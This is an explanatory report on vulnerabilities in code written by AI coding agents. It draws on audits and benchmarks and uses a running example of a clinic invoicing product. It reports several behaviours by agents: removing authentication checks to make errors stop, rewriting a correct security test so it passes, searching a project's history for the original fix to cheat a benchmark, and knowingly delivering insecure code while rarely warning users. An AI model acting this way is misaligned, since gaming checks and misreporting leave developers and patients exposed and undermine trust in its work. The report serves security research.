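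| Insecure instructions | Knowledge | 9 (0.8%) | The owner tells the agent to put a secret key in the frontend |
| Demo-oriented design | Objective | 174 (14.7%) | Login accepts any password so that the owner can show the product to clinics quickly |
| Function-fix side effects | Objective | 100 (8.4%) | The agent removes a login check because it causes an error |
| Incomplete change propagation | Memory | 110 (9.3%) | A new check protects new endpoints but not older ones |
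| Forgotten obligations | Memory | 50 (4.2%) | A "to do" comment stands where the role check should be, and the product goes live |

The researchers inferred these causes from the code and its history because they did not have the conversations between users and agents. They counted an insecure instruction only if somebody had saved it in the repository or a comment referred to it. If a user typed "skip the login for now" only in a chat window, the researchers probably put the resulting flaw in another category. The two researchers' initial labels agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.82), but they could both have been wrong about why an agent did something.

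### The request leaves the rule out

More than half of the flaws fall under "hidden security rules", meaning the code broke a rule that the request never mentioned. Deng and colleagues give the examples of hashing passwords (storing them in a scrambled form), validating users' input and enforcing security checks on the server. These are good practice in almost any web product, so an agent could apply them without being told. Other rules depend on the company, such as whether a parent may download a teenager's invoices. The category doesn't separate the two kinds, so it is unclear how many of the 658 flaws an agent could have avoided without asking the owner.

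According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), generated code can be insecure even without an attacker, because the models' objective favours code that runs and does what the request literally asks. People usually leave security requirements out of their requests.

Professional developers also leave security out of their prompts. For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them do coding tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had just been interviewed about it. Only two caught a security problem that the task description hadn't pointed out.

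One task was to build an endpoint for updating a user's profile. In one session, the agent's code took the user ID from the request body, so anyone could edit someone else's profile by sending a different ID. The participant noticed this immediately. However, the agent had followed the task description, which listed `user_id` among the fields the endpoint should accept. A developer who gave the same instruction at work would probably have got the same flaw.

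The sample is small, and engineers may take more care when real customers are involved. One participant was satisfied with his result but said he wouldn't have been in his actual job.

### The tests check only that the feature works

At the clinic company, the agent tests the PDF endpoint only by having a patient download their own invoice, so the test passes despite the flaw.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) found that this is typical of how agents write tests. The researchers gave agents 90 test-writing tasks in real open-source projects, then replaced the code under test with a version that did nothing and reran the tests, which should now have failed. When the strongest models' tests still passed, they often covered a lot of code but checked very little about the result.

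For example, GPT-5.4 tested the function that handles incoming mail in paperless-ngx, a document archive. It used messages that the program had already seen, so the correct result was to do nothing, and the version of the function that did nothing passed. More generally, agents tested what a function should do but rarely what it should not do. This habit is especially harmful for access rules, which are largely about what the code should not do. Models newer than those in the study may write better tests.

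The project's existing tests are unlikely to catch access flaws. Liu and colleagues note that web applications' own test suites mostly cover general functions and rarely cover the endpoints and roles involved in such a flaw. Asking for secure code doesn't fully prevent vulnerabilities either. *SecureForge* (2026) reports that 12.7% of models' outputs were vulnerable and still passed their unit tests, even though the prompts asked for secure code and named the weaknesses the researchers would look for.

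### Silent failures

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for code that passes its functional checks but is insecure. The paper puts agents' code through four levels of checks. The last column of this table shows how the clinic's PDF endpoint would probably do at each level.

| Level | What it checks | The PDF endpoint |
|---|---|---|
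| L0, syntax | The code contains no syntax errors | Passes |
| L1, function | The available functional tests pass | Passes |
| L2, static analysis | The static analyser Bandit reports no high-severity flaw | Passes |
| L3, exploitability | A risk score stays below a threshold; the score rises if the code combines user input with dangerous operations, such as running system commands | Probably passes |

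A silent failure passes L0 and L1 but raises a flag at L2 or L3, and a researcher then confirms the flaw by hand. Despite its name, L3 searches the code for patterns and adds up points instead of attacking the program.

The researchers ran seven agent frameworks on 150 Python tasks in which the agent had to make insecure code secure. Of 1,030 usable runs, 252 were flagged, and the researchers confirmed 170 of these as silent failures, which they sorted into three categories.

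In 82 cases (48.2%), the agent left out a protection that the task required. In about half of these, it kept a dangerous function from the original code, often while tidying up around it, for instance by renaming variables. In another 52 cases (30.6%), the agent added a new flaw. Most of these flaws were in configuration, and in ten cases the agent had written a password or key directly into the code.

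In the other 36 cases (21.2%), the agent added an inadequate protection, meaning one that an attacker could get around. One agent tried to keep users inside a permitted folder by comparing file paths as plain text, which doesn't account for the different ways of writing the same path. Inadequate protections had the highest average risk score.

The clinic's PDF endpoint is a case of inadequacy, because it checks the clinic but not the patient. *SecProbe* (2026) describes a similar case in which the instructions did tell the agent to serve files from a vault only to registered callers. The agent's code blocked requests for files outside the vault, but still let a guest download a file from inside it.

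The proportions in Bai and colleagues' study probably don't apply to access control. The sample includes only flaws that Bandit or the L3 pattern search flagged, and neither would usually detect a missing ownership check. All seven frameworks also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. On 26 of the tasks, at least three frameworks produced the same type of flaw, but that may only be because they used the same model.

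Four of the frameworks divide the work among several agents with different roles. In one task, the planning agent left out a rule restricting which files a user could read, the programming agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent approved the result after checking that it was complete. The study found that reviewing agents rarely caught the flaws in its sample. The sample excluded any flaw that a reviewing agent caught and the programming agent then fixed, so this finding doesn't show how often such reviews work.

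### The agent loosens a control to clear an error

The developer now tries the download link, but the server returns an error because the request has no token. The frontend's code adds the token to the requests it makes, but a plain link that opens in a new tab doesn't include it. The developer pastes the error into the chat and asks the agent to fix it.

The shortest fix is to delete the `@login_required` line. The query then fails because no logged-in user supplies a clinic number, so the agent deletes the `clinic_id` condition too. The link now works, but anyone on the internet can download any invoice by its number. A proper fix would have the frontend fetch the PDF with the token, or have the server issue a link that works for one file and expires after a minute.

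Deng and colleagues attribute 100 flaws to fixes of this kind and rate 77 of them as high or critical severity. In one application, the agent responded to a Supabase login error by adding a second login route with a username and password written into the code. An agent works until the errors stop, and removing a control can stop an error just as effectively as fixing its cause. The developer's request also makes removing a control more likely, because it mentions the broken link but not the invoices that the login check protects.

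*The Memory Trap* (2026) describes an agent, Claude Opus 4.7, loosening a failing test. The test expected that an unknown role called "ghost" couldn't delete things, but a permission function treated unknown roles as administrators. The agent couldn't edit the file containing that function. In two runs, it instead left the test alone and reported a security bug.

In two other runs, the agent had a note from its earlier work repairing ten outdated tests, with instructions to fix the test and leave the read-only code alone. Both times, it rewrote the correct test to expect that "ghost" could delete things, and the test passed. In one message, it still said the function had a real security bug. Four runs are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show how a habit that makes sense for outdated tests can lead an agent to rewrite a correct one.

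The other kind of objective defect starts with the design. Agents often build something that will look good in a demo, and the owner then puts it online. One application kept the tokens for users' accounts on other services in the browser, "encrypted" with base64, which anyone can reverse. According to a comment in the code, this was for a demo.

### Later changes skip older endpoints

Suppose the clinic company discovers the leak, and a developer asks the agent to write one function that checks whether a user may read an invoice, and to use it from now on. The agent adds it to the PDF endpoint and to every endpoint it writes afterwards. But the older `/api/invoices/export` endpoint still runs its own query, and nobody has asked the agent to look at it.

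Deng and colleagues found 110 flaws of this type. In one application, the agent had written a check called `validateApiKey`, which rejects requests without a valid key. In simplified form, the code looked like this:

```js
// New endpoints: the check runs first
app.use("/api/v1", validateApiKey, v1Router);

// Older endpoints: no check
app.post("/whisper-transcribe", handler);
```

The application had 11 older endpoints without the check. An agent can also make the opposite mistake by adding a new endpoint that bypasses a check used everywhere else. In both cases, the new code may look fine in a pull request because the reviewer sees the changed lines but not the older endpoints, including any that should have changed too.

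Raghavendra and colleagues saw the same weakness in tasks unrelated to security. They asked agents to reorganise code without changing what it did, which often meant editing many files. In a meaningful share of tasks, even the best model missed some of the places that needed editing.

Sometimes the agent records that something is missing, and then nobody returns to it. Another application had a login endpoint much like this:

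```js
app.post("/api/auth/signin", async (req, res) => {
  const user = await findUser(req.body.email);
  // TODO: check the password once we store one
  req.login(user);
});
```

The users table had no password column yet, so the agent let people log in with only their email address and left a reminder. The application went live this way, so anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user. Deng and colleagues found only 50 of these forgotten obligations but rated 90% of them as high or critical severity, compared with 58% of the flaws from hidden security rules. No other common failure mode had as large a share of serious flaws.

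An agent can also leave out a requirement because of how a task is split up within a single conversation. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write code that rejects unusually large messages, which an attacker could use to overload a server. The model included this check when it received the whole task at once but left it out when the same task arrived over several turns. Developers often work this way, asking for a feature and then adding to it.

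### Copying flaws from neighbouring code

The PDF endpoint was insecure partly because the agent copied a check that was right for staff but too weak for patients. If the original endpoint had contained no check, the agent might have left it out of the new one too. Sun and colleagues tested whether agents copy such flaws by giving them identical tasks and changing only the security of the surrounding code.

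In their first experiment, the agent had to build 24 small web backends in each of four programming frameworks, for a total of 96 tasks. In some runs, the project was otherwise empty. In others, it already contained up to five finished applications in neighbouring folders, each sharing at least one type of potential flaw with the new task. The researchers had made a secure and an insecure version of each of these applications, both of which worked. The agent didn't need these applications for its task, and the prompt didn't mention them.

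In the second experiment, the researchers chose 20 places in five real C and C++ projects where the code had once had a memory-safety flaw, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for some data. They removed the code at each place and asked the agent to write it again. Each project had similar code elsewhere, and the researchers prepared one version with this similar code secure and another with it insecure.

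The table gives the average change in the secure-pass rate, in percentage points.

| | Insecure neighbours compared with none | Secure neighbours compared with none | Gap between secure and insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web backends (3 agents) | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |
| C and C++ projects (5 agents) | Not measured | Not measured | 35.4 |

Every agent did worse when the surrounding code was insecure than when it was secure. In the web experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, at 12.5 points. In the C and C++ experiment, the gaps ranged from 25 to 49 points. GPT-5.6 Sol again had the largest, with its secure-pass rate falling from 91% to 42%.

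In one task from OpenSC, a smart card software project, GPT-5.6 Sol had to write code that builds a file path. It read another file in the project that did nearly the same thing. When that file checked that the path would fit in the available space, the agent included the check. When the researchers had removed the check, the agent left it out, and their attack worked.

Agents mainly copied the specific flaws they saw in neighbouring applications. When those applications had only types of flaw that couldn't occur in the new task, the effect on the agent's code was small and inconsistent. This counts against the idea that seeing bad code makes an agent generally careless.

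### Why the effect was larger in C and C++

The 3.4 and 35.4 figures are not directly comparable, because the first compares insecure neighbours with no neighbours and the second compares insecure code with secure code. The matching figure for the web experiment is 7.8 points, which is still far below 35.4.

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the agent needs the existing code. An agent writing a new web backend in its own folder can ignore the code around it, but an agent filling a hole in a C program has to read the surrounding code to find out how the program works. The study's design probably contributed too. The researchers chose the C and C++ tasks because the project contained very similar code, and then gave that code exactly the flaw they were testing for. In the web tasks, the neighbouring code only had the same type of flaw.

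The scoring also differed. A web backend had to pass every functional and security test, so it could fail for many reasons unrelated to the code around it, while the C and C++ code only had to build and withstand one attack.

The clinic's PDF endpoint resembles both experiments because it is web code and the agent can't write it without reading how the product stores invoices and identifies users. An existing invoice endpoint with no ownership check would be a very close template, so the effect could well be larger than 7.8 points. Access flaws, however, were not among the three types that agents copied most readily in the web experiment. Those were badly protected credentials, file paths that escape their folder, and user input that runs as code in a browser. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents copy missing ownership checks within a single SaaS product.

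### Telling the agent to follow the existing style

Developers often ask agents to match existing code because consistent code is easier to maintain. Sun and colleagues found that this instruction strengthened copying, so secure neighbouring code helped more and insecure neighbouring code did more harm. For the model GLM 5.3, the drop caused by insecure neighbouring web code doubled from 4.5 to 9 points. In C and C++, the gap between secure and insecure code grew to between 39 and 55 points. Under this instruction, the effect was also stronger when there was more neighbouring code.

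They also tried warning the agents to be careful with existing code and not to copy bugs from it. In the web experiment, this removed the harm from insecure neighbouring code for Claude Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3 and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. Compared with the instruction to follow the style, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code for all three. The agents seemed to rely less on existing code in general, without getting better at telling good examples from bad ones.

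A general reminder to follow security best practices substantially raised the secure-pass rate when there was no neighbouring code. It reduced the harm from insecure neighbouring code but didn't remove it. In the C and C++ experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol with this reminder wrote secure code every time when the neighbouring code was secure, but only 68% of the time when the neighbouring code was insecure. With either the warning or the reminder, the five agents' secure-pass rates were still 11 to 32 points lower when the neighbouring code was insecure than when it was secure.

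Telling an agent to "follow the existing style" is therefore useful for security if all of a company's endpoints check ownership properly. But if a few don't, the instruction will help spread the flaw, and each copy gives the next agent another example to follow.

### Whether agents lack the knowledge

Agents can often identify the flaws in insecure code they have written, which is evidence against attributing those flaws to a lack of knowledge, as the label "knowledge defects" does. Sun and colleagues asked agents that had written vulnerable C or C++ code in projects with insecure examples to review their work and report any bugs. The three agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 75.8%.

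When asked in a separate copy of each conversation why it had written the code that way, the agent said in 76.5% of cases that it had followed other code in the project, which had a similar flaw. There is good reason to believe these explanations, even though an agent may make up a plausible one afterwards, because the experiments had already shown that changing the surrounding code changes the result.

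Agents rarely warned the user about the flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of its vulnerable implementations and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%. The other three agents never did.

The 69.9% figure needs some caution because asking about bugs strongly hints that there might be one, and finding a flaw in finished code can be easier than avoiding it while also trying to make the code work. The researchers asked only about vulnerable code, so it's unknown how often the agents would have reported the same flaw in code that didn't have it. Even so, an agent that can name a specific flaw in its own code almost certainly knows about that type of flaw.

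Deng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They restored projects to the point before one of 70 flaws appeared, asked an agent to build the same feature, and repeated this under various conditions for a total of 1,680 runs. The flaw reappeared in 434 runs. In 90 of those, or about 21%, the agent noted the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a comment or warning instead of a fix. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports the same behaviour, including a model's comment that its own code was highly insecure for a real application.

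The 21% is a minimum, because an agent may detect a risk without writing it down. Each combination of flaw and conditions ran three times, and the results differed between runs in 22% of the combinations. An agent that writes secure code in one run and insecure code in another can avoid the flaw but doesn't do so reliably. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) adds that giving a model the relevant security requirements made its code more secure without any change to the model.

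Many of the 658 flaws from hidden security rules may therefore have occurred because the agent failed to use knowledge it had. This is more hopeful than if the agent lacked the knowledge, since a reminder or a second look could get the agent to use it.

Reminders will probably help less with access rules that are specific to one company. The flaws that agents recognised in their own work were memory errors, which are wrong in any program and visible in the code. A reminder can't help an agent follow a rule that the company hasn't written down anywhere the agent would look.

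## How often generated code is insecure in controlled tests

The same test results can give quite different rates of insecure code, depending on whether the rate covers all attempts or only the working ones. If 80 of an agent's 100 attempts work and 50 of those also withstand attacks, the secure-pass rate is 50% of all attempts, but 37.5% of the working solutions (30 of 80) are insecure.

The secure-pass rate is better for comparing agents, because an agent gets no credit for code that is safe only because it does nothing. The insecure share better reflects the risk a company faces, since developers usually notice code that doesn't work and merge code that does. An agent's secure-pass rate and insecure share can both rise if it makes more features work but secures few of the extra ones.

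The earliest well-known figure comes from Pearce and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot completed in security-sensitive situations were vulnerable. Copilot was then a completion tool. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks and lists this study among those that didn't test whether the code worked.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, presented for the software engineering conference ICSE 2026, Dai, Xu and Tao criticised how researchers had evaluated methods for generating safer code. Researchers had often measured security on one set of tasks and correctness on another, usually relying on a single static analyser to judge security. When Dai, Xu and Tao tested both on the same code, they found that some methods had improved security by deleting the risky lines or producing code unrelated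 to the task.

### Small backends written from scratch

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the same program is both correct and secure. It has 28 scenarios, such as a forum, a shopping cart and a store for users' secrets. A model builds each one in 14 web frameworks across six programming languages, for a total of 392 tasks, working from a description of the application and a formal specification of its endpoints. The researchers run the finished program in an isolated environment, check its endpoints against the specification, and then attack it. Some attacks send malicious requests, while others search the database for passwords stored as plain text. About half of the working programs had a flaw that the attacks could exploit.

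That result is for models from early 2025. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on the same scenarios. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote a working program in 81% of tasks and a working, secure one in 60%, so about a quarter of its working programs were insecure.

A smaller run from October 2026 gave a similar secure-pass rate. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* used the 28 scenarios in one framework with no security instructions. Of the 28 programs, 26 worked and 17 (61%) were also secure, so 35% of the working programs were insecure. In two further runs with an agent, 16 of 23 and 18 of 24 working programs were secure. These samples are small, and the standard 95% confidence interval for the 35% figure runs from about 19% to 54%.

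Because an agent can run and test its code, it might do better than a model that answers once. Von Arx and colleagues compared the two, using the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

| Model and method | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single answer | 57% | 52% | 9% |
| GPT-5 in Codex | 74% | 59% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, single answer | 80% | 70% | 13% |
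| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 81% | 54% | 33% |

With GPT-5, the agent had the higher secure-pass rate, but the insecure share of its working programs more than doubled. A company that merged every working program would have received more features and more vulnerabilities. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent did worse on both measures.

The agents' worse results may be due to their prompts rather than their tools. The researchers told the models that answered once to follow security best practices, but told the agents to write their own tests for correctness and security, an instruction that may work less well.

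### New attacks on the same programs

A successful attack is strong evidence of a flaw, because the program did something it should not, but a failed attack rules out very little. If a tester changes the invoice number in the clinic product's URL and gets nothing back, the patient search may still return every clinic's patients. A secure-pass rate based on attacks is therefore an upper limit, and further sound attacks can lower it but not raise it.

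Von Arx and colleagues built a system in which a language model writes new scenarios, functional tests and attacks. The system keeps an attack only if it succeeds against a vulnerable version of a program and fails against a repaired one. They first used it to write new tests for the 28 existing scenarios, then ran those tests on programs that models had already written. Claude Sonnet 4.5's secure-pass rate fell from 60% to 44% for the same code.

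One scenario was a service that searches files for text. The human experts had tried to make it search outside its permitted folder. The new tests also checked for another type of flaw by hiding a system command in the search text, in case a program passed that text to a command-line search tool. This attack failed against all 174 working programs, so it did not lower the score. In an image-sharing service, the experts had uploaded one malicious web page in place of an image. The new tests added two malicious files in SVG, an image format that can contain code, and only 6% of the 121 working programs passed.

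Across all the models, the new attacks flagged more than twice as many working programs as insecure as the experts' older attacks did. A researcher read all 71 new security tests and found only one unsound, so false alarms are unlikely to explain much of the increase. But the new attacks also missed 164 programs that the older attacks had caught, mostly because they never checked for passwords stored as plain text. Since each set of attacks found flaws that the other missed, the true secure-pass rate is probably below 44%.

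Functional tests can be wrong too. In a scenario about converting images to an animation, a mix-up between seconds and milliseconds made the original test reject most correct programs. Such errors lower the secure-pass rate for reasons unrelated to security.

The same system then produced AutoBaxBench, a set of 40 new scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again came first. Of its programs, 83% worked and 36% both worked and were secure, so more than half of the working programs were insecure. On the ten hardest scenarios, which average five endpoints, 25% of its programs both worked and were secure.

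Running the new attacks on the old scenarios accounted for 16 points of the drop from 60% to 36%, and the harder new scenarios accounted for only about eight.

Sun and colleagues took their web tasks from this set. For newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, they show the scores without neighbouring code only in a chart and give figures only for the changes from those scores, so they report no exact overall rates. Their results also show another reason why attacks undercount flaws. In a note-sharing application, the test for badly protected credentials found nothing because a missing authorization check had already exposed the same data. A developer who added the missing check would then have discovered the second flaw.

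### Features added to real projects

At a SaaS company, an agent more often adds a feature to a large existing product than writes a small product from scratch. Zhao and colleagues built SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature-adding tasks, from past mistakes in open-source Python projects.

The researchers started with more than 20,000 commits in which developers had fixed a vulnerability, and kept those that also added suitable tests. For each task, they went back to the version before the fix and had an agent remove the vulnerable feature. Another agent wrote a request for that feature, describing what it should do but not how to make it secure. The agent being tested then had to rebuild the feature. The projects averaged 236,000 lines of code. The researchers used each project's older tests to check whether the feature worked, and the tests from the security fix to check whether the old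 vulnerability had returned. They also read the security tests and rewrote any that would have rejected an equally secure solution.

The test covered twelve combinations of agent and model, all given a brief general reminder about security in their instructions. The open-source SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working features. Its features worked in 57.0% of tasks but were both working and secure in only 11.8%, so 79% of the working features were vulnerable. No combination produced working, secure features in more than 12.9% of tasks.

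One of the vulnerable features checked passwords in Django, a popular web framework. Django's developers had made the check take about the same time whether or not an account had a usable password. The agent's version worked, but it returned immediately if there was no usable password, so an attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames existed. In the clinic product, that could reveal who is a patient.

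The 79% figure does not apply to agent-written code in general. Zhao and colleagues chose these tasks because a human programmer had already got each one wrong, so the tasks are unusually error-prone. The original programmers would have scored 0% on the same measure. The benchmark shows that agents often repeat people's security mistakes, but not whether they make more of them than people do.

### Scores of 2026 models

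The newest model in Zhao and colleagues' paper is Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, has tested later models on an extended version of the benchmark. Its *Is AI coding safe?* describes 200 tasks and a check for cheating that the company added because some agents had searched a project's version history for the original fix.

Secure-pass rates then rose quickly. In April, *Claude Opus 4.7 sets new records* (Haynes, 2026) reported the first scores above 20%. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 37.4%, with GPT-6 Astra just behind, according to *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026). The last column of this table is calculated from the other two rates.

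| Month in 2026 | Model and agent | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 69.8% | 10.1% | 86% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor | 84.4% | 7.8% | 91% |
| March | GPT-5.4 in Codex | 62.6% | 17.3% | 72% |
| April | Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 87.2% | 20.1% | 77% |
| April | Claude Opus 4.7 in Cursor | 91.1% | 22.9% | 75% |
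| June | Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 59.8% | 19.0% | 68% |
| June | Claude Fable 5 in Cursor | 72.6% | 29% | 60% |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

In Claude Code, the secure-pass rate nearly quadrupled in seven months, but more than half of the best model's working features still contained the vulnerability the task was about.

A model that produces more working features does not necessarily produce safer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 produced far more working features than GPT-5.4 but fewer than half as many secure ones. When Zhao and colleagues compared two Google models in SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro produced twice as many working features as the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but about 65% of each model's working features were insecure.

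The agent software also affects the results. In June, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos-grade hype* (Compagna, 2026) reported a secure-pass rate of 19.0% for Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code. A week later, *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reported 29% for the same model in Cursor. The Claude Code run had a record number of timeouts, which may explain part of the gap. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little if they ran in different agents.

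The trend itself is somewhat uncertain because Endor Labs had to re-evaluate some early results and changed its scoring rules during the year. Its *Recall, not reasoning* reports that cheating and scoring errors had inflated those early results, including the ones for Claude Opus 4.8. The number of tasks probably stayed constant, since the published percentages all fit a total of 179 scored tasks.

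Newer models may also have memorized the answers, since the original fixes are public and may have been in their training data. Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* explains that the company leaves some tasks out of the score and uses them to detect recall. This can't catch every case, because a model can draw on a memorized fix without reproducing it closely. The clinic company's code is private, so an agent working on it would have no published fix to recall and might do worse than these scores suggest.

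### Veracode's completion tests

Veracode, which sells security tools, reports in its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) that models chose secure code in about 56% of tasks, only slightly more than the 55% in its first report. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 68%, lower than the 72% scored by the previous year's leader, GPT-5 Mini.

Veracode's tasks are much smaller than those in the other tests. Each task gives a model a single function with part of its code removed and a comment describing what the missing part should do. The model fills the gap without an agent's tools or access to the rest of the program. The test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four flaw types and four programming languages.

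Veracode's own static analyser then checks the result. Nobody runs the code to see whether it works, so a model could in principle pass by leaving out the risky operation. Veracode reviewed a small sample by hand and found this extremely rare.

The 56% average conceals a sharp split between the flaw types. These are the average pass rates for all the models Veracode has tested:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Secure |
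|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The code protects data with a method that attackers can break | 87% |
| SQL injection | A user's text becomes part of a database command | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | A user's text runs as code in another person's browser | 15% |
| Log injection | A user's text forges entries in a log | 12% |

A model that always avoided the first two flaws and never avoided the last two would score 50%. Six of the 11 models in the latest round scored between 50% and 53%. The average may therefore have stayed flat mainly because models keep failing to avoid the last two flaws.

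The task format probably contributes to that failure. To prevent log injection, a programmer needs to know whether the logged text came from a user and whether other code has already cleaned it. Veracode acknowledges that this can't be determined from one function, but describes the problem as a limitation of the models' architecture. An agent with access to the repository could look it up, but Veracode didn't test whether one would.

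The company has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the analyser used to judge the code and ends the report by offering a demonstration. However, it publishes its method in enough detail for readers to see these limits. The figure is reasonable evidence about how models complete isolated functions, but a poor estimate of how often a coding agent's finished feature is insecure.

Broken access control is not among the four flaws. Veracode chose flaws that its analyser detects accurately and that a description of the function is enough to avoid. It excluded flaws that depend on knowledge of the application, and checking whether a user owns a record requires that knowledge.

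### How many of these tests involve authorization

The attack-based benchmarks do test some access rules. This table counts scenarios with a test for improper access control or incorrect authorization.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What decides whether code is secure | Coverage of authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BaxBench* scenarios with von Arx and colleagues' new attacks | 392 | Attacks | 8 of 28 scenarios |
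| AutoBaxBench | 560 | Attacks | 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Sun and colleagues' web tasks | 96 | Attacks | 14 of 24 scenarios |
| SusVibes | 186 | Tests from real security fixes | Some tasks, within a broader category |
| Veracode | 80 | Static analyser | None |

SusVibes is hard to use for this purpose. Zhao and colleagues report results for broken access control, but OWASP's category of that name also includes path traversal, in which a user reaches files outside a permitted folder. In this category, 33% of Claude 4 Sonnet's working solutions for developer tools were secure, compared with none of those for three other kinds of software. None of Gemini 2.5 Pro's working solutions for developer tools were secure, but 50% of those for AI software were. These large differences suggest that there were only a few tasks for each kind of software.

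The most direct figures come from von Arx and colleagues' new attacks on the original 28 scenarios. Across three versions of the tests, 3–4% of working programs failed a test for incorrect authorization, 1–3% failed one for improper access control, and 34–48% failed to validate users' input properly. So most of the insecurity in these programs had little to do with who can see whose records.

The percentages may understate the risk to personal data because they include programs such as a calculator and a PDF converter, which have no private records to protect. Results also vary widely by scenario. In an application that produces invoices, 95% of the 104 working programs passed the authorization test, compared with 35% of 147 in an uptime-monitoring service and 3% of 65 in a task board with a spreadsheet export.

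It is unclear why the task board did so badly. If its specification never said whose tasks were private, the attack may have tested a rule that the models were never given. When von Arx and three others reviewed a sample of the new scenarios, they judged about a fifth of the specifications ambiguous, though they often disagreed with one another. A developer's request at the clinic company could easily be just as ambiguous, and leaving out the unstated rule there could expose real patients' data.

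These rates are also hard to apply to a SaaS product because the test programs are so small. The original scenarios average 1.9 endpoints, and the hardest new ones average five. If 3% of two-endpoint programs had an authorization flaw, a product with 220 endpoints, the median in Duarte and colleagues' benchmark, would have about three at the same rate per endpoint.

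## How often working applications built by agents are insecure

Benchmark programs don't hold anyone's records, so their flaws harm nobody. To learn what reaches the public, Deng and colleagues audited 200 vibe-coded applications that were live on the internet and found at least one exploitable flaw in 182 of them (91%). If the sample was random, the 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 94%.

### How the researchers chose and tested the 200 applications

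The researchers started with 74,800 GitHub repositories that contained traces of Claude Code or Lovable. Removing those that were tiny, huge, barely documented or not applications left 38,078. The 90% threshold for AI authorship cut this to 9,041, of which 8,695 were web applications. Of those, 984 had a working public address, and the researchers drew 200 of the 984 at random.

Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, running models from different companies, then each audited every application twice, once with each of two sets of security instructions. These audits produced 11,150 reports. Merging reports of the same flaw and dropping flaws that AI had not introduced left 2,125 candidates. Another agent traced how an attacker could reach each one and tried a harmless probe on the live site, which reduced the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers then separately checked the code and the website for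 each remaining flaw, and counted only the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

About 44% of the merged candidates failed these checks, so a raw list of AI-reported flaws can greatly overstate the problem. The audit may also have missed some flaws. Two outside researchers reviewed 20 of the applications without seeing its results and found nothing new. The audit method found about 96% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice application. Both results are reassuring, but human reviewers can overlook the same flaws as AI auditors, and Juice Shop's flaws are much better documented than those of an ordinary website.

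Broken access control was the largest category, with 339 flaws across 64% of the applications. The researchers rated 268 of these flaws (79%) as high or critical severity. Backend code, where one would expect to find missing ownership checks, contained 261 (77%), frontend code contained 77, and configuration files contained one. OWASP's category also includes flaws such as path traversal, so the share of applications with a faulty rule about who may see whose records is probably somewhat below 64%. Authentication failures, which can expose the same records, affected 51.5% of the applications.

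One of the applications, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large volume of customer information through broken access control and had a second flaw that let an attacker run commands on its server. For most of the 1,186 flaws, the audit establishes only that somebody could exploit them. It did not measure how many people's data had already been accessed without authorization.

### Flaws per application and per thousand lines

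The total number of flaws in the clinic product matters most to a patient whose records it holds, because an attacker may need only one. Flaws per thousand lines of code are more useful for comparing how carefully different people or agents write code, since larger programs offer more opportunities for mistakes. In the audit, one measure rose while the other fell.

| Lines of code | Applications | Average flaws per application | Flaws per 1,000 lines |
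|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| 5,000–8,000 | 78 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 8,000–20,000 | 83 | 6.28 | 0.53 |
| Over 20,000 | 24 | 12.38 | 0.22 |
| All | 200 | 5.93 | 0.41 |

The largest applications had nearly six times as many flaws as the smallest, but only about a quarter as many per line of code. At the smallest applications' rate, they would have averaged about 48 flaws each.

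Flaw density may fall as applications grow because more of the code only draws screens, where a mistake rarely matters for security. Merging duplicate reports could also turn the same mistake on ten endpoints into one flaw, and AI auditors may miss more in a large codebase. If either of the last two is the main reason, the large applications are worse than the table suggests.

The share of AI-generated code found to be flawed is much lower when counted by file. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) found no identifiable flaw in 87.9% of the AI-attributed files it collected from public GitHub repositories. This figure and the finding that 91% of applications are insecure can both be true, because an application contains many files. The median application in the collection of 9,041 had 100 files. If 12% of files had a flaw, applications of that size would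 average 12 flawed files, and very few would have none.

### Why a reviewed SaaS product may differ

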